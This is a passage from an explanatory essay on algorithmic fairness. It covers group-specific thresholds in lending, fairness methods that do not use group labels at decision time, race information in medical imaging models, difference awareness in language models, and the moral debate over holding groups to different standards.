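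Hardt and colleagues defend these costs as a good incentive. A lender that maximises profit may not bother to learn how to assess a small group, which leads it to refuse creditworthy members of that group. Under equal opportunity, the lender bears the cost of assessing the group poorly, and unlike the applicants, it can address the problem by collecting better data.

The percentages illustrate the method and are a poor guide to what a real lender would lose. The study counted defaults on any account because this shows the differences between the rules more clearly. At a score of 620, the chance of default on a particular new loan was only about 2%. The ranking of the rules by cost can also change. For the invented lender, statistical parity is nearly as cheap as equal opportunity and much cheaper than equalised odds. One reason is that a default costs this lender less than a repaid loan earns,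 so it loses little by approving B's middle scorers. If it broke even only at an 82% chance of repayment, like the lender in the study, it would lose money on any loans it made under these three rules, so its best option would be to lend to nobody, which satisfies all three.

### What the lottery does to applicants

*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) examines how the randomised rule treats individuals in the same credit data. In their version of the rule, white applicants with scores of 49.5 and 25 on the paper's scale both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the one with 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Some Black applicants have a 97.2% chance, but no white applicant does, and no Black applicant has the 50% chance.

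These jumps break the Lipschitz condition of Dwork and colleagues, who had used lotteries to avoid them. Small and colleagues replace the single probability between the two thresholds with a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The applicant with 49.5 is then 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with 25, depending on the shape of the curve, and accuracy and equalised odds hardly change. This removes the jumps only within each group, so two applicants from different groups can still have the same score and different chances. Small and colleagues accept this because they assume that two people from different groups are never similar, so they avoid the comparison that Dwork and colleagues found hardest.

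Lotteries also have a practical weakness because a refused applicant can apply again, as Tang and Zhang point out. Someone with a 50% chance of approval who applies four times has a 94% chance of being approved at least once. Allowing a small difference between the groups' rates may make the lottery unnecessary. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, give an example in which exactly equal rates require randomisation, but fixed thresholds are enough if the rates may differ by up to five percentage points.

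### Two explanations for the same error rates

Equal opportunity and equalised odds depend only on the decisions or scores, the group labels and the outcomes. Hardt and colleagues use two imaginary lenders to show that these criteria leave out information most people would want.

The first lender's score combines an applicant's financial record with a feature that only indicates the person's group, such as the language spoken at home. It uses this feature because one group defaults more often. The second lender's score uses only wealth, which itself determines who repays and differs between the groups. The paper constructs the two cases so that the scores, labels and outcomes have exactly the same statistics. A test based on these statistics alone must therefore give both lenders the same result, even though many people would say that only the first is profiling its applicants.

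The correction is also the same in both cases. For the first lender, it removes the effect of group membership and leaves the financial record. For the second, it adds an adjustment for group membership to a score that had none, which the authors call "corrective discrimination". They conclude that comparing error rates cannot prove whether a lender is fair, but that a gap is a reason to investigate.

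### Tests of the method since 2016

Many researchers assumed that such a simple method must lose accuracy unnecessarily, and hundreds of papers tried to improve on it, mostly by changing the training data or the training process. Tang and Zhang prove that a classifier trained to satisfy equalised odds, with access to all the features, can do at least as well as one adjusted after training, and sometimes better.

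Cruz and Hardt compared group-specific thresholds with other fairness methods by training 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models predicted such things as income, employment and health insurance. Cruz and Hardt suspected that some "fair" methods had looked good only because they started from a better score. To see how good each fair model's underlying score was, they reset its group thresholds for accuracy alone, a step they call "unprocessing". They then applied group-specific thresholds to the most accurate score on each dataset. At every level of fairness, this matched or beat all the other methods they tested.

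The two results are compatible. Hardt and colleagues had already proved that applying thresholds to a nearly optimal score gives a nearly optimal fair rule. Standard models probably produce nearly optimal scores on tabular data, such as census records. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and they take no position on whether anyone should equalise error rates.

Later work has extended the method. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, use one procedure for statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, including when decisions have more than two options. The procedure adds a penalty or discount to each option, depending on the person's group, and picks the option with the lowest total. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) starts with randomised thresholds, which it treats as a standard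 tool for equalising error rates. It then adjusts the stakes of each decision so that positive decisions are also equally predictive in each group.

*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) looks for thresholds that satisfy a different criterion, sufficiency. For a lender, this means that approved applicants repay at the same rate in every group, and that refused applicants would too. A calibrated score with a single threshold does not guarantee this. Suppose high scorers repay 80% of the time and middle scorers 50%, whatever their group. If most of the approved applicants in A are high scorers and most of those in B are middle scorers, the approved applicants in A will repay more often. The paper finds the best rule with a geometric method similar to the one for ROC curves, but reports that for some groups no rule satisfies the criterion. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine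 Learning* (2025), the best rule may even use an upper limit in some groups, so that the lender approves people below a certain score.

Researchers still use the original method. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) uses group-specific thresholds when predicting which patients will stay in treatment for opioid use disorder. Its software can choose randomly between thresholds when fixed ones cannot meet the fairness requirement exactly.

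In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied colleges that buy software to predict which students will not finish their programmes. A college usually cannot change the vendor's model, so adjusting its output is one of the few options. The researchers built a stand-in for such a model from 168,550 student records at an Ontario college and tried six adjustments. One set a separate threshold for each group so that the model would predict success for about half of the students in that group. The share of successful students whose success the model correctly predicted fell from 92% to 63% among domestic students and from 98% to 50% among international students. The college would have had to offer help to about half of all students, but its advisers could reach only between 8% and 25%.

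Much of this damage came from the 50% target, which the researchers chose. The model had originally predicted success for 76% of domestic students and 92% of international students, and a shared target between those figures would have flagged far fewer people. Their finding that one adjustment widened the gap between the groups is harder to dismiss. The adjustment changed borderline predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group, which was defined as the smallest group. International students were the smaller group but already had the more favourable predictions. When the researchers identified the disadvantaged group from the predictions instead, the same procedure narrowed the gap.

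### Medical images at a shared threshold

Hospitals face a similar choice when a model that reads medical images makes more mistakes for one group. The model may be worse at distinguishing sick from healthy people in that group, in which case it needs better training. Or it may distinguish them equally well in each group but give higher scores to people in one group, sick and healthy alike. A shared threshold then produces different error rates, which separate thresholds could correct without retraining.

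Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested which explanation fits 133 models, using more than 700,000 chest X-rays, skin images and retinal images. They measured how well each model ranks images using the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random image with a disease scores higher than a random image without it. This measure does not depend on a threshold. They also compared error rates at one threshold for everyone, chosen so that the model would detect 80% of cases in a separate set of images.

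Two of the hospitals with chest X-rays had recorded patients' race. At each hospital, none of the 117 models showed a statistically significant racial difference in ranking. But the false positive rate differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at the first hospital and 54 at the second. In the typical model, the racial group with the most false alarms had 12 more per 100 healthy X-rays than the group with the fewest at the first hospital, and 6 more at the second.

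Groups with fewer false alarms often had more missed disease, as would happen if their scores were simply lower. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical model raised a false alarm on 13% of healthy X-rays from Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% of those from white patients. It detected 50% of the cases in Hispanic or Latino patients and 70% of those in white patients. Training on racially balanced data did not help. Lotfinia and colleagues tested another 299 models, including some built on a network with random, untrained settings, and found the same pattern.

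If the groups' ROC curves are the same, each group can reach the same point on the curve at its own threshold, so fixed thresholds could equalise both error rates without a lottery. The study does not establish that the curves are the same, because two curves can enclose the same area and have different shapes. The test for differences in ranking was also not very sensitive. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the typical observed difference at the first hospital was 0.060, but a difference typically had to exceed 0.082 to count as significant, even before the correction for testing many models. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine their thresholds before they retrain a model, but they did not test any method of changing thresholds.

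Lower thresholds also create more work for staff. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), a study of rare findings on chest X-rays, points out that catching more cases helps only if staff can review all the extra images. One of the study's two test sets had five or fewer cases for many combinations of finding and patient group, which is too few to set a reliable threshold for each group.

Blood tests for heart attacks offer some evidence that group-specific thresholds can increase diagnoses without greatly improving patients' health. These tests measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and the normal upper limit is higher in men than in women. *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin*, a medical review, describes a study of 1,126 patients with suspected heart attacks in which separate thresholds for each sex raised the share of women diagnosed from 11% to 22%, and the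 share of men from 19% to 21%. In a Swedish study of 12,489 patients, sex-specific thresholds also led to more diagnoses but had no major effect on patients' later heart health.

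## Can the same result be reached without the label at decision time?

A lender with group-specific thresholds has to know every applicant's group. The disparate learning processes that Lipton and colleagues examine are meant to avoid this. They use group labels only in training, so they are attribute-blind when making decisions.

### Training with the label, deciding without it

Developers can reach the same result without the label at decision time in several ways. Some change the training data, for example by relabelling some past refusals of minority applicants as approvals before training. Others penalise the model during training for scores that correlate with group membership, or set a limit on that correlation.

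American employment law explains much of the appeal of disparate learning processes. Courts distinguish disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which is unjustified harm to a protected group from an apparently neutral practice. An employer who sets a separate threshold for each sex to avoid a disparate impact claim may face a disparate treatment claim instead. A disparate learning process seems to avoid both, because it makes results more equal without using anyone's sex at decision time. It also fits the common intuition that two applicants with identical files should get the same decision.

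Lipton and colleagues warn that leaving the label out at decision time may satisfy the law less well than it seems. A formula has "treatment parity", in their technical sense, if it does not take the label as an input. Such a formula can still amount to disparate treatment, because the legal concept also covers deliberate discrimination through a stand-in, such as a literacy test for voters.

### Why group thresholds are more accurate

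Suppose a lender must approve a fixed share of each group. It makes the fewest mistakes by approving the members of each group who are most likely to repay. Under any other rule with the same approval rates, the lender refuses someone while approving a member of the same group who is less likely to repay. Swapping those two people would raise the expected number of repaid loans without changing either group's approval rate. The best rule is therefore to use group-specific thresholds, approving everyone in each group whose likelihood of repaying is above that group's cutoff.

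Lipton and colleagues show that group-specific thresholds are also the most accurate way to meet looser versions of statistical parity, such as a rule that one group's approval rate must be at least 80% of the other's. A method that doesn't use the group label but has the same approval rates is less accurate unless it makes the same decisions as the thresholds. The proof assumes that the lender knows each person's true chance of repaying, and it does not directly cover equal opportunity.

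A blind method can make the same decisions if the applicant's other features $x$ reveal the group exactly. In that case $g = h(x)$ for some function $h$, and the lender can replace any rule $f(x, g)$ with $f(x, h(x))$. The new rule doesn't use the label as an input, but it makes the same decision as the old one for every applicant. Lipton and colleagues think it should be no less legally suspect. They add that blind methods give developers a reason to collect features that reveal people's group, even if those features are unrelated to the outcome.

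More often, the file only partly reveals the group. Suppose the hypothetical lender also records whether applicants live in the north or south of the city. At every score level, 80% of group A live in the north and 80% of group B live in the south. Within each group, people with the same score are equally likely to repay regardless of where they live. The lender must approve 425 people from each group and wants as many of them as possible to repay.

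With the label, the lender approves all the high scorers, all of B's middle scorers and a random quarter of A's middle scorers, and about 548 of these 850 people would repay. Without the label, its best rule is to approve all the high scorers, all the middle scorers in the south, 13% of the low scorers in the south and 3% of the middle scorers in the north, and about 530 of those approved would repay.

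The loss of 18 repaid loans is small, but the blind rule also changes who gets a loan within group B. About 58 middle scorers in the north lose the loans they would have had under group thresholds, and about 58 low scorers in the south get loans instead. Of those who lose out, 40% would have repaid, compared with 16% of those who replace them. The rule treats northern and southern applicants differently only because where they live is a clue to their group.

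### Hair length and work experience

Lipton and colleagues show the same effect in a hiring simulation. They generated 2,000 candidates, about half of them women, then trained a model on 70% of them and tested it on the rest. The simulated employer had hired on work experience alone, and a candidate's chance of being hired passed 50% at about ten years. Men had 11 years of experience on average and women 5, so the employer had hired far more men. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in past hiring.

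The researchers then applied a published blind method that limits the correlation between sex and the model's decisions. It nearly equalised the hiring rates, but did so by favouring applicants with long hair. Several men gained jobs because they had long hair, and several women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old practice would have hired, were rejected because they had short hair. These women were among the best qualified in the group the method was supposed to help.

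Employers are unlikely to record hair length, so the researchers also tested the method on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university. Men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other information in the applications, such as country of origin and field of interest, was only weakly related to an applicant's sex.

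An ordinary model trained on the altered records admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The blind method raised this to 77.6%, its limit. It changed 43 applicants from admission to rejection, including 5 women whose files resembled men's. Group-specific thresholds reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and almost 100% if accuracy could fall by up to one percentage point. The blind method harmed few women here, and the bias was artificial. The method's limit matters more in practice.

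The researchers repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The table gives the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of everyone else's, so 100% means parity. The last column gives this percentage for group-specific thresholds at the same accuracy as the blind method.

| Prediction | Protected feature | Ordinary model | Blind method | Group-specific thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
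| High income | Sex | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to marketing | Marital status | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | Sex | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee leaves | Marital status | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer leaves | Marital status | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The blind method matched the thresholds only on the marketing data. On the credit data it moved the results further from parity and lowered accuracy from 82% to 74%. Some of these failures come from this particular method, which uses an approximation. Another blind method might do better, though the theorem limits by how much.

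### Replacing the label with a probability

A more recent method makes the guess about group membership explicit. The procedure of Xian and Zhao has a version for lenders who do not know an applicant's group. It estimates the probability that the applicant belongs to each group and averages the group thresholds using those probabilities as weights. For statistical parity, the lender approves an applicant with features $x$ when

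$$P(Y=1 \mid x) \ge \sum_{g} P(G=g \mid x)\, t_g.$$

Suppose the invented lender's thresholds are 60% for A and 35% for B. A middle scorer in the south has an 80% chance of belonging to B, so the threshold is $0.2 \times 60\% + 0.8 \times 35\% = 40\%$. Since 42% of middle scorers in the south would repay, they get loans. For middle scorers in the north, the threshold is 55% and only 48% would repay, so the lender rejects them. It approves all high scorers and rejects all low scorers, regardless of region. Overall, the lender approves 41% of A and 36.5% of B. The gap would be much larger if it approved everyone with a middle or high score, at 65% of A and 42.5% of B.

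The estimated probabilities must be right on average, but they need not identify anyone's group with confidence. Xian and Zhao prove that the method achieves the intended level of fairness if the group predictor is "multicalibrated". Roughly, this means that among people whom the model treats alike, the predicted share of each group matches the real share. If only 60% of the south's middle scorers belonged to B, the lender would misjudge the gap between the groups. Equal opportunity and equalised odds are harder to achieve because the lender must estimate group and outcome jointly.

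Even with perfect estimates, the averaging disadvantages some individuals. A middle scorer from B who lives in the north faces the 55% threshold, while one from A who lives in the south faces 40%. The lender also now estimates every applicant's group instead of asking for it.

### What a blind rule offers

Blind rules have practical advantages. Applicants do not have to tell a lender their race or sex, which they may be reluctant to do if they expect to be treated worse for it. Someone who leaves the group field blank gets a decision the same way as everyone else. The lender still needs labels, but only for some past cases. Xian and Zhao's method trains its predictors on labelled records and can then set the thresholds using applicants whose group and outcome are both unknown.

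Disparate learning processes may also carry less legal risk. Lipton and colleagues, despite their criticisms, say that they fit well with *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about a promotion test for firefighters, because they resemble designing a fair test in advance. The lower risk may justify the loss of accuracy, since the invented lender lost only about 3% of its repaid loans. A lender legally barred from using the label can't use the more accurate rule anyway, so it must choose between a blind fairness method and no correction.

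### Models that find race in medical images

A lender can delete the label from a loan file, but removing a patient's race from an X-ray is much harder. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. On chest X-rays, the models achieved an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.91 to 0.99, where guessing scores 0.5, even at hospitals that had supplied no training images. Models that distinguished Black from White patients scored 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

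Radiologists generally believe that they cannot see race in such images, and the researchers could not find out how the models do it. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and using age, sex, disease and body size together gave only 0.65. Models usually did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. They could even identify race in images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. A less clear-cut result came from a model trained on data with the same mix of diseases in each group, which had an AUC of only 0.75.

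Because these models were trained to predict race, they don't show whether a model trained to detect disease also encodes race. An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), tested this with a model trained only to detect disease. The researchers froze it and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal features. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86, so the disease model had picked up a good deal of information about race.

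In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared a model with three radiologists on 480 chest X-rays. The model was trained on images and medical reports, without demographic labels. Its internal features identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while the radiologists did only slightly better than chance. A doctor who checks the model's diagnoses against the images therefore can't easily tell whether race is affecting the diagnoses.

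A model can contain information about race without using it to diagnose disease, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, patient characteristic and training method. However, the more accurately a model's features revealed a characteristic, the more its error rates tended to differ between groups. For race and the detection of fluid around the lungs, the correlation was 0.71. This is consistent with models using race as a shortcut, though a correlation across models does not prove it.

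Gichoya and colleagues conclude that "colorblind" models may be impossible in medical imaging, but the Boston study suggests that removing some of the group information from a model is possible and useful. One of its training methods penalises a model when a second network can predict the patient's group from the model's features. At the original hospital, such methods narrowed the gaps in error rates with little loss of overall accuracy, although fairer models often had worse calibration.

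The strongest evidence for blind methods came from hospitals outside Boston. Yang and colleagues tested 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and patient characteristic. The model with the smallest gap in Boston did not reliably have the smallest gap elsewhere. On average, it worked better to choose the model whose features revealed least about patients' groups. But only one of the five outside datasets recorded race, so most of this evidence concerns age and sex.

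How much a model can learn about race also depends on the type of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could predict age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but not race. Any success with race seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between racial groups, and it did not carry over well to other hospitals. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that models could predict race very accurately from heart MRI scans, but mostly from areas outside the heart, such as fat under the skin. Cropping the image tightly around the heart made race harder to predict. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that training on altered copies of images also made race harder to detect and improved fairness. Developers can remove some of the information about race, but they have to test how much remains.

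### Language models that treat every group alike

Users often mention a group in their questions to a language model. Blindness then means giving the same answer whichever group the question mentions. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that this is sometimes a mistake, and they call the ability to recognise such cases "difference awareness". For example, the military draft in the United States has applied only to men, and a synagogue hiring a director may consider only Jewish candidates.

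They reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences. They then built eight tests of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer treats two groups differently in half of the questions and the same in the other half. Four tests concern facts, such as law and employment statistics, and four concern values, such as which groups should receive help to enter an occupation.

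The researchers use two measures. Let $A$ be the number of questions, out of the 1,000 that call for a distinction, in which the model picks the right group. Let $W$ be the number of questions, out of the other 1,000, in which it wrongly picks either group. Then

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{1000}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+W}.$$

The first measures how often the model makes a distinction when it should, and the second falls when it also makes distinctions where it should not. Random answers score one third on both.

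The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on existing fairness tests, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on those tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores. Telling the models to be unbiased lowered their DiffAware scores in nearly every case, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was.

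The factual tests provide stronger evidence, because a wrong answer about the law is wrong on any view of fairness. A low score on the tests about values may only mean that the model's answers differ from the researchers' views on issues such as affirmative action. Wang and colleagues accept that people may dispute the answers to the values tests, and advise against averaging the eight tests into one score.

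*DART* (2026) later retrained a small model, raising its accuracy on difference-awareness questions from 39.0% to 68.8%. It also found that gains in accuracy could come with more harmful explanations, which took a separate step to fix.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) think models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four tests about values. On the affirmative action questions that called for a distinction, GPT-5.6 Luna picked the right group 77% of the time. It averaged 25% after three follow-up prompts, two that told it to avoid bias and one that only repeated the question.

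The researchers then prompted models to classify whether group membership was relevant before answering. This raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score on the same questions to 90%. But the model classified group membership as relevant in 97% of all the affirmative action questions, although it was relevant in only half. Its overall accuracy fell from 60% to 52%, which means that it correctly treated the groups alike in only about 14% of the cases that called for it, down from 44%. On questions about which of two phrases is more harmful, the two-step prompt raised the model's overall accuracy from 60% to 69%.

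## Is it fair to hold groups to different thresholds?

Under the equal opportunity rule described earlier, the invented lender approves 225 of group B's 300 middle scorers, who each have a 40% chance of repaying. It refuses all 300 of group A's middle scorers, who each have a 50% chance. A refused applicant from A could complain that the lender approved people who were less likely to repay. Much of the debate over group-specific thresholds is about whether that complaint is justified.

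### The case for a single standard

Corbett-Davies and Goel would side with the applicant from A. They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using the group label if it helps, and then treating equally risky people alike. The threshold comes from the costs and benefits of the decision. If a repaid loan earns the lender $b$ and a default costs it $c$, then lending to someone with a chance $p$ of repaying is worthwhile when

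$$p\,b \ge (1-p)\,c, \quad \text{which means} \quad p \ge \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

With the earlier figures of 56 and 44, the threshold is 44%. The formula does not include the applicant's group, so the group can affect the decision only by changing the estimate of $p$.

This standard applies to the chance of repaying, not to the lender's raw score. In the loan example, a lender that follows it accepts A's middle scorers and refuses B's, so it has two thresholds on the score but only one on risk. The moral dispute is mainly about thresholds on risk.

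Any other rule wastes loans. If the lender gave B's 225 middle-score loans to middle scorers in A, about 112 would be repaid rather than 90. Corbett-Davies and Goel liken this waste to what economists call taste-based discrimination, where a decision-maker gives up some benefit to avoid dealing with certain people.

They also argue that different thresholds can hurt both groups, using data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. If society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, judges should detain anyone with at least a 25% chance of committing one. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates is to set the threshold at 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The 2018 text assigns 17% to Black defendants, but this must be a slip, because it then describes the threshold for white defendants as too strict and the one for Black defendants as too lenient.)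 Under these thresholds, judges would detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. If most victims live in the same community as the offender, Black communities would suffer more crime.

In *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019) measure how far a classifier departs from the single standard by counting the people whose decisions differ from those the standard would give. For the invented lender's equal opportunity rule, the count is 525 of the 2,000 applicants: 300 middle scorers in A and 225 in B. In their experiments, requiring more equality between groups usually increased such departures. They warn that this may harm people with another disadvantage, such as women of the favoured race.

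### Why error rates differ under one standard

Under the single standard in the loan example, 90% of the people in A who would repay get loans, but only 30% of those in B do. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a gap like this is poor evidence of unfairness. In their view, fairness depends on whether the lender requires the same chance of repayment from everyone at the margin, where the decision changes. Error rates also count people far from the margin, a problem economists call infra-marginality.

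Suppose 200 more members of B apply, each with a 90% chance of repaying. The lender approves them all, and B's true positive rate rises from 30% to 56%, even though the lender's standard and its decisions on the original applicants haven't changed.

Error rates can differ between groups even when their base rates are the same. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The prediction is "heads" whenever the label is above 50%.

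| Room | Chance of heads | People | Prediction | Land heads | Land tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 12 | Heads | 9 | 3 |
| A | 12.5% | 8 | Tails | 1 | 7 |
| B | 60% | 10 | Heads | 6 | 4 |
| B | 40% | 10 | Tails | 4 | 6 |

Half the coins in each room land heads. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the rule misses 10% of the heads in A and 40% in B. The rates differ because room B has more coins that are hard to predict. The rule does not use information about which room a coin is in, and no other rule would predict better, so Hedden concludes that predictions can be fair without equal error rates.

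Similarly, in the Broward data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants for violent offences, compared with 12% of white defendants. A model that predicted these rearrests ranked risk slightly more accurately among Black defendants than among white defendants, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 against 0.75, yet its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants.

Because of infra-marginality, groups can have different false positive rates even when judges hold them to the same threshold. A higher rate may mean that a group has more high-risk members, or that judges detain its members at a lower level of risk. Somebody has to check the thresholds to find out which.

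### When recorded outcomes are biased

The single standard depends on accurate risk estimates. Suppose that 30 of the 180 defaulters among B's middle scorers failed to repay only because earlier lenders had charged them more interest. On ordinary terms, 150 of the 300 would repay, the same share as in A. The lender should then accept B's middle scorers at its 44% threshold. It would be applying the same standard to a better estimate, even if it looked like a lower standard for B.

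This problem is worse with criminal records because they show arrests, not crimes. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) describes an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. The state defended it with figures showing that police arrested more young men than young women for drunk driving. Justice Brennan of the US Supreme Court doubted the figures, suspecting that police arrested reckless young men but escorted reckless young women home.

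Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this objection and call biased outcome data "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". They suggest predicting violent crime, where arrests seem to follow offending more closely than for drug crime. They are less worried about lending, since a missed payment is exactly what the lender wants to predict. But a missed payment can depend on the terms of the loan, as in the example above. Lenders also see repayment only from people who received loans, so they may know little about the people they usually refuse.

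Biased records are a reason to correct the data, but they are not by themselves a reason to equalize error rates. The lender uses the same records to count true positives, so a person wrongly recorded as a defaulter is left out of the group that equal opportunity protects. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reliable outcomes.

### Who pays for poor predictions?

Even with perfect records, the lender cannot identify everyone who would repay, and it misses far more of them in B than in A. Grant calls a problem of this kind "evidentiary unfairness", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict success, so those who would repay find it harder to show that they would.

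Better information could help them without a change in the standard. Suppose rent records split B's middle scorers into 150 people with a 70% chance of repaying and 150 with a 10% chance. The lender would approve the first 150, which would raise B's true positive rate from 30% to 65%. The lender would also earn another 3,900, so it would buy the records if they cost less than that. If B were a tenth of the size, the gain would be only 390, which might not cover the cost of the records.

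Hardt and colleagues argue that equal opportunity gives lenders an incentive to predict better. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that error rates can differ for reasons other than poor information. In the Broward data, they could equalise false positive rates by making the predictions for Black defendants worse, averaging high and low risks together until the area under the curve fell to 0.57. Which Black defendants judges detained would then depend more on luck than on how dangerous they were.

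This is a good objection to equalising only false positive rates. Equalised odds would rule out the trick, because such blurred predictions would also identify a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. The argument about incentives is stronger for credit than for Broward, since Hardt and colleagues found that credit scores were less accurate for minorities.

### Effects beyond the single decision

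The formula for the 44% threshold counts only the lender's gains and losses. A loan can also help a family build wealth, and a college may teach all its students better if they come from varied backgrounds. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that such effects can justify different standards for different groups. They cite a theoretical model by Hu and Chen in which group-based thresholds encourage members of an under-represented group to invest in education and training, until the thresholds are no longer needed.

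Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, show how a college could include diversity in its aims. It would give an applicant with record $x$ the value

$$u(x) = P(\text{graduates if admitted} \mid x) + \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{applicant belongs to B}],$$

where $\lambda$ is the extra weight the college gives to admitting a member of B, an under-represented group. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the college admits everyone whose value is at least 0.5. It then accepts applicants from B with a 40% chance of graduating but requires 50% from those in A. These are the figures in the loan complaint, but now the college can give a reason for the difference, and critics can argue about the size of $\lambda$.

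Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that fairness constraints are usually a worse way to pursue these goals. One constraint they study is a version of equalised odds, which compares students who would graduate if the college admitted them. In almost all cases, another policy would produce both more graduates and more diversity than the constrained one. The proof applies to people who care about those two results, so somebody who values equal error rates for their own sake could accept it and still want the constraint.

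The harm done by a mistake can also differ between people. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a single parent, whose detention may harm society more than that of a defendant without children. If the benefit of preventing a crime is 100 and the harm of detention is 25 for one defendant and 30 for another, the same calculation gives thresholds of 25% and 30%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar argument to Long, who thinks thresholds should differ when mistakes harm one group more than another.

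Harm to borrowers can also be a reason against a lower threshold. Of the 225 middle scorers in B whom the equal opportunity rule approves, 135 would default, and they may face fees and find it harder to borrow again. Anyone who defends the rule as a benefit to B has to weigh the losses of those 135 against the gains of the 90 who would repay.

### Two lenders with identical statistics

Hardt and colleagues describe two imaginary lenders with identical statistics, although only the first seems to profile its applicants. At each lender, half the applicants belong to group A, where 88% would repay, and half to group B, where 12% would.

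The first lender sees a financial record $f$, which is 1 on average for people who would repay and −1 for those who would not, plus random noise. It also knows the applicant's group from the language spoken at home, so its most accurate score is $r = f + 1$ for A and $r = f - 1$ for B. The second lender sees only wealth $w$, so its most accurate score is $r = w$. Either way, the chance of repayment is

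$$P(Y=1 \mid r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2r}}.$$

Consider one applicant from each group:

| | Applicant from A | Applicant from B |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score $r$ | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Chance of repaying | 95% | 27% |
| Financial record, if the first lender is scoring | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wealth, if the second lender is scoring | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Score corrected for equalised odds | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Many people would welcome the correction at the first lender, because the two applicants have identical financial records. At the second, they might object that the correction treats a richer and a poorer applicant as equals, although the richer one is far more likely to repay.

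Both lenders satisfy Corbett-Davies and Goel's single standard, including the one that marks people down for the language they speak at home, because the score $r$ is calibrated in both cases and is the best available estimate of risk. Seeing all the features would not be enough to tell the lenders apart either, because the same data fit both causal explanations. An investigator has to find out what the features mean and why they predict repayment.

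Even when we know the first story is true, the correction has a drawback. If the first lender approves everyone with a financial record above zero, it requires an 88% chance of repayment from A and only 12% from B. In this example, group membership helps a great deal in predicting repayment, even though using it looks like profiling.

### Judging people by group statistics

The first lender gives the applicant from B a lower score because of what other members of B have done. A common objection is that this fails to treat the applicant as an individual. The same objection applies to equal opportunity thresholds, since the lender refuses an applicant from A with a middling score because of how the score performs across whole groups. A lender that followed the objection strictly could use only one threshold, on a score that ignores group membership.

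Liu and Liang (2020) defend the demand for individualised evidence, but they also set out a serious challenge to it, which is that evidence about an individual is often statistical too. Hearing someone call another person "sweetie" suggests that they are a couple, but only because people usually keep such words for their partners. Likewise, a record of paying bills on time predicts repayment because other people with similar records have repaid, so a lender that refused to generalise could not make predictions.

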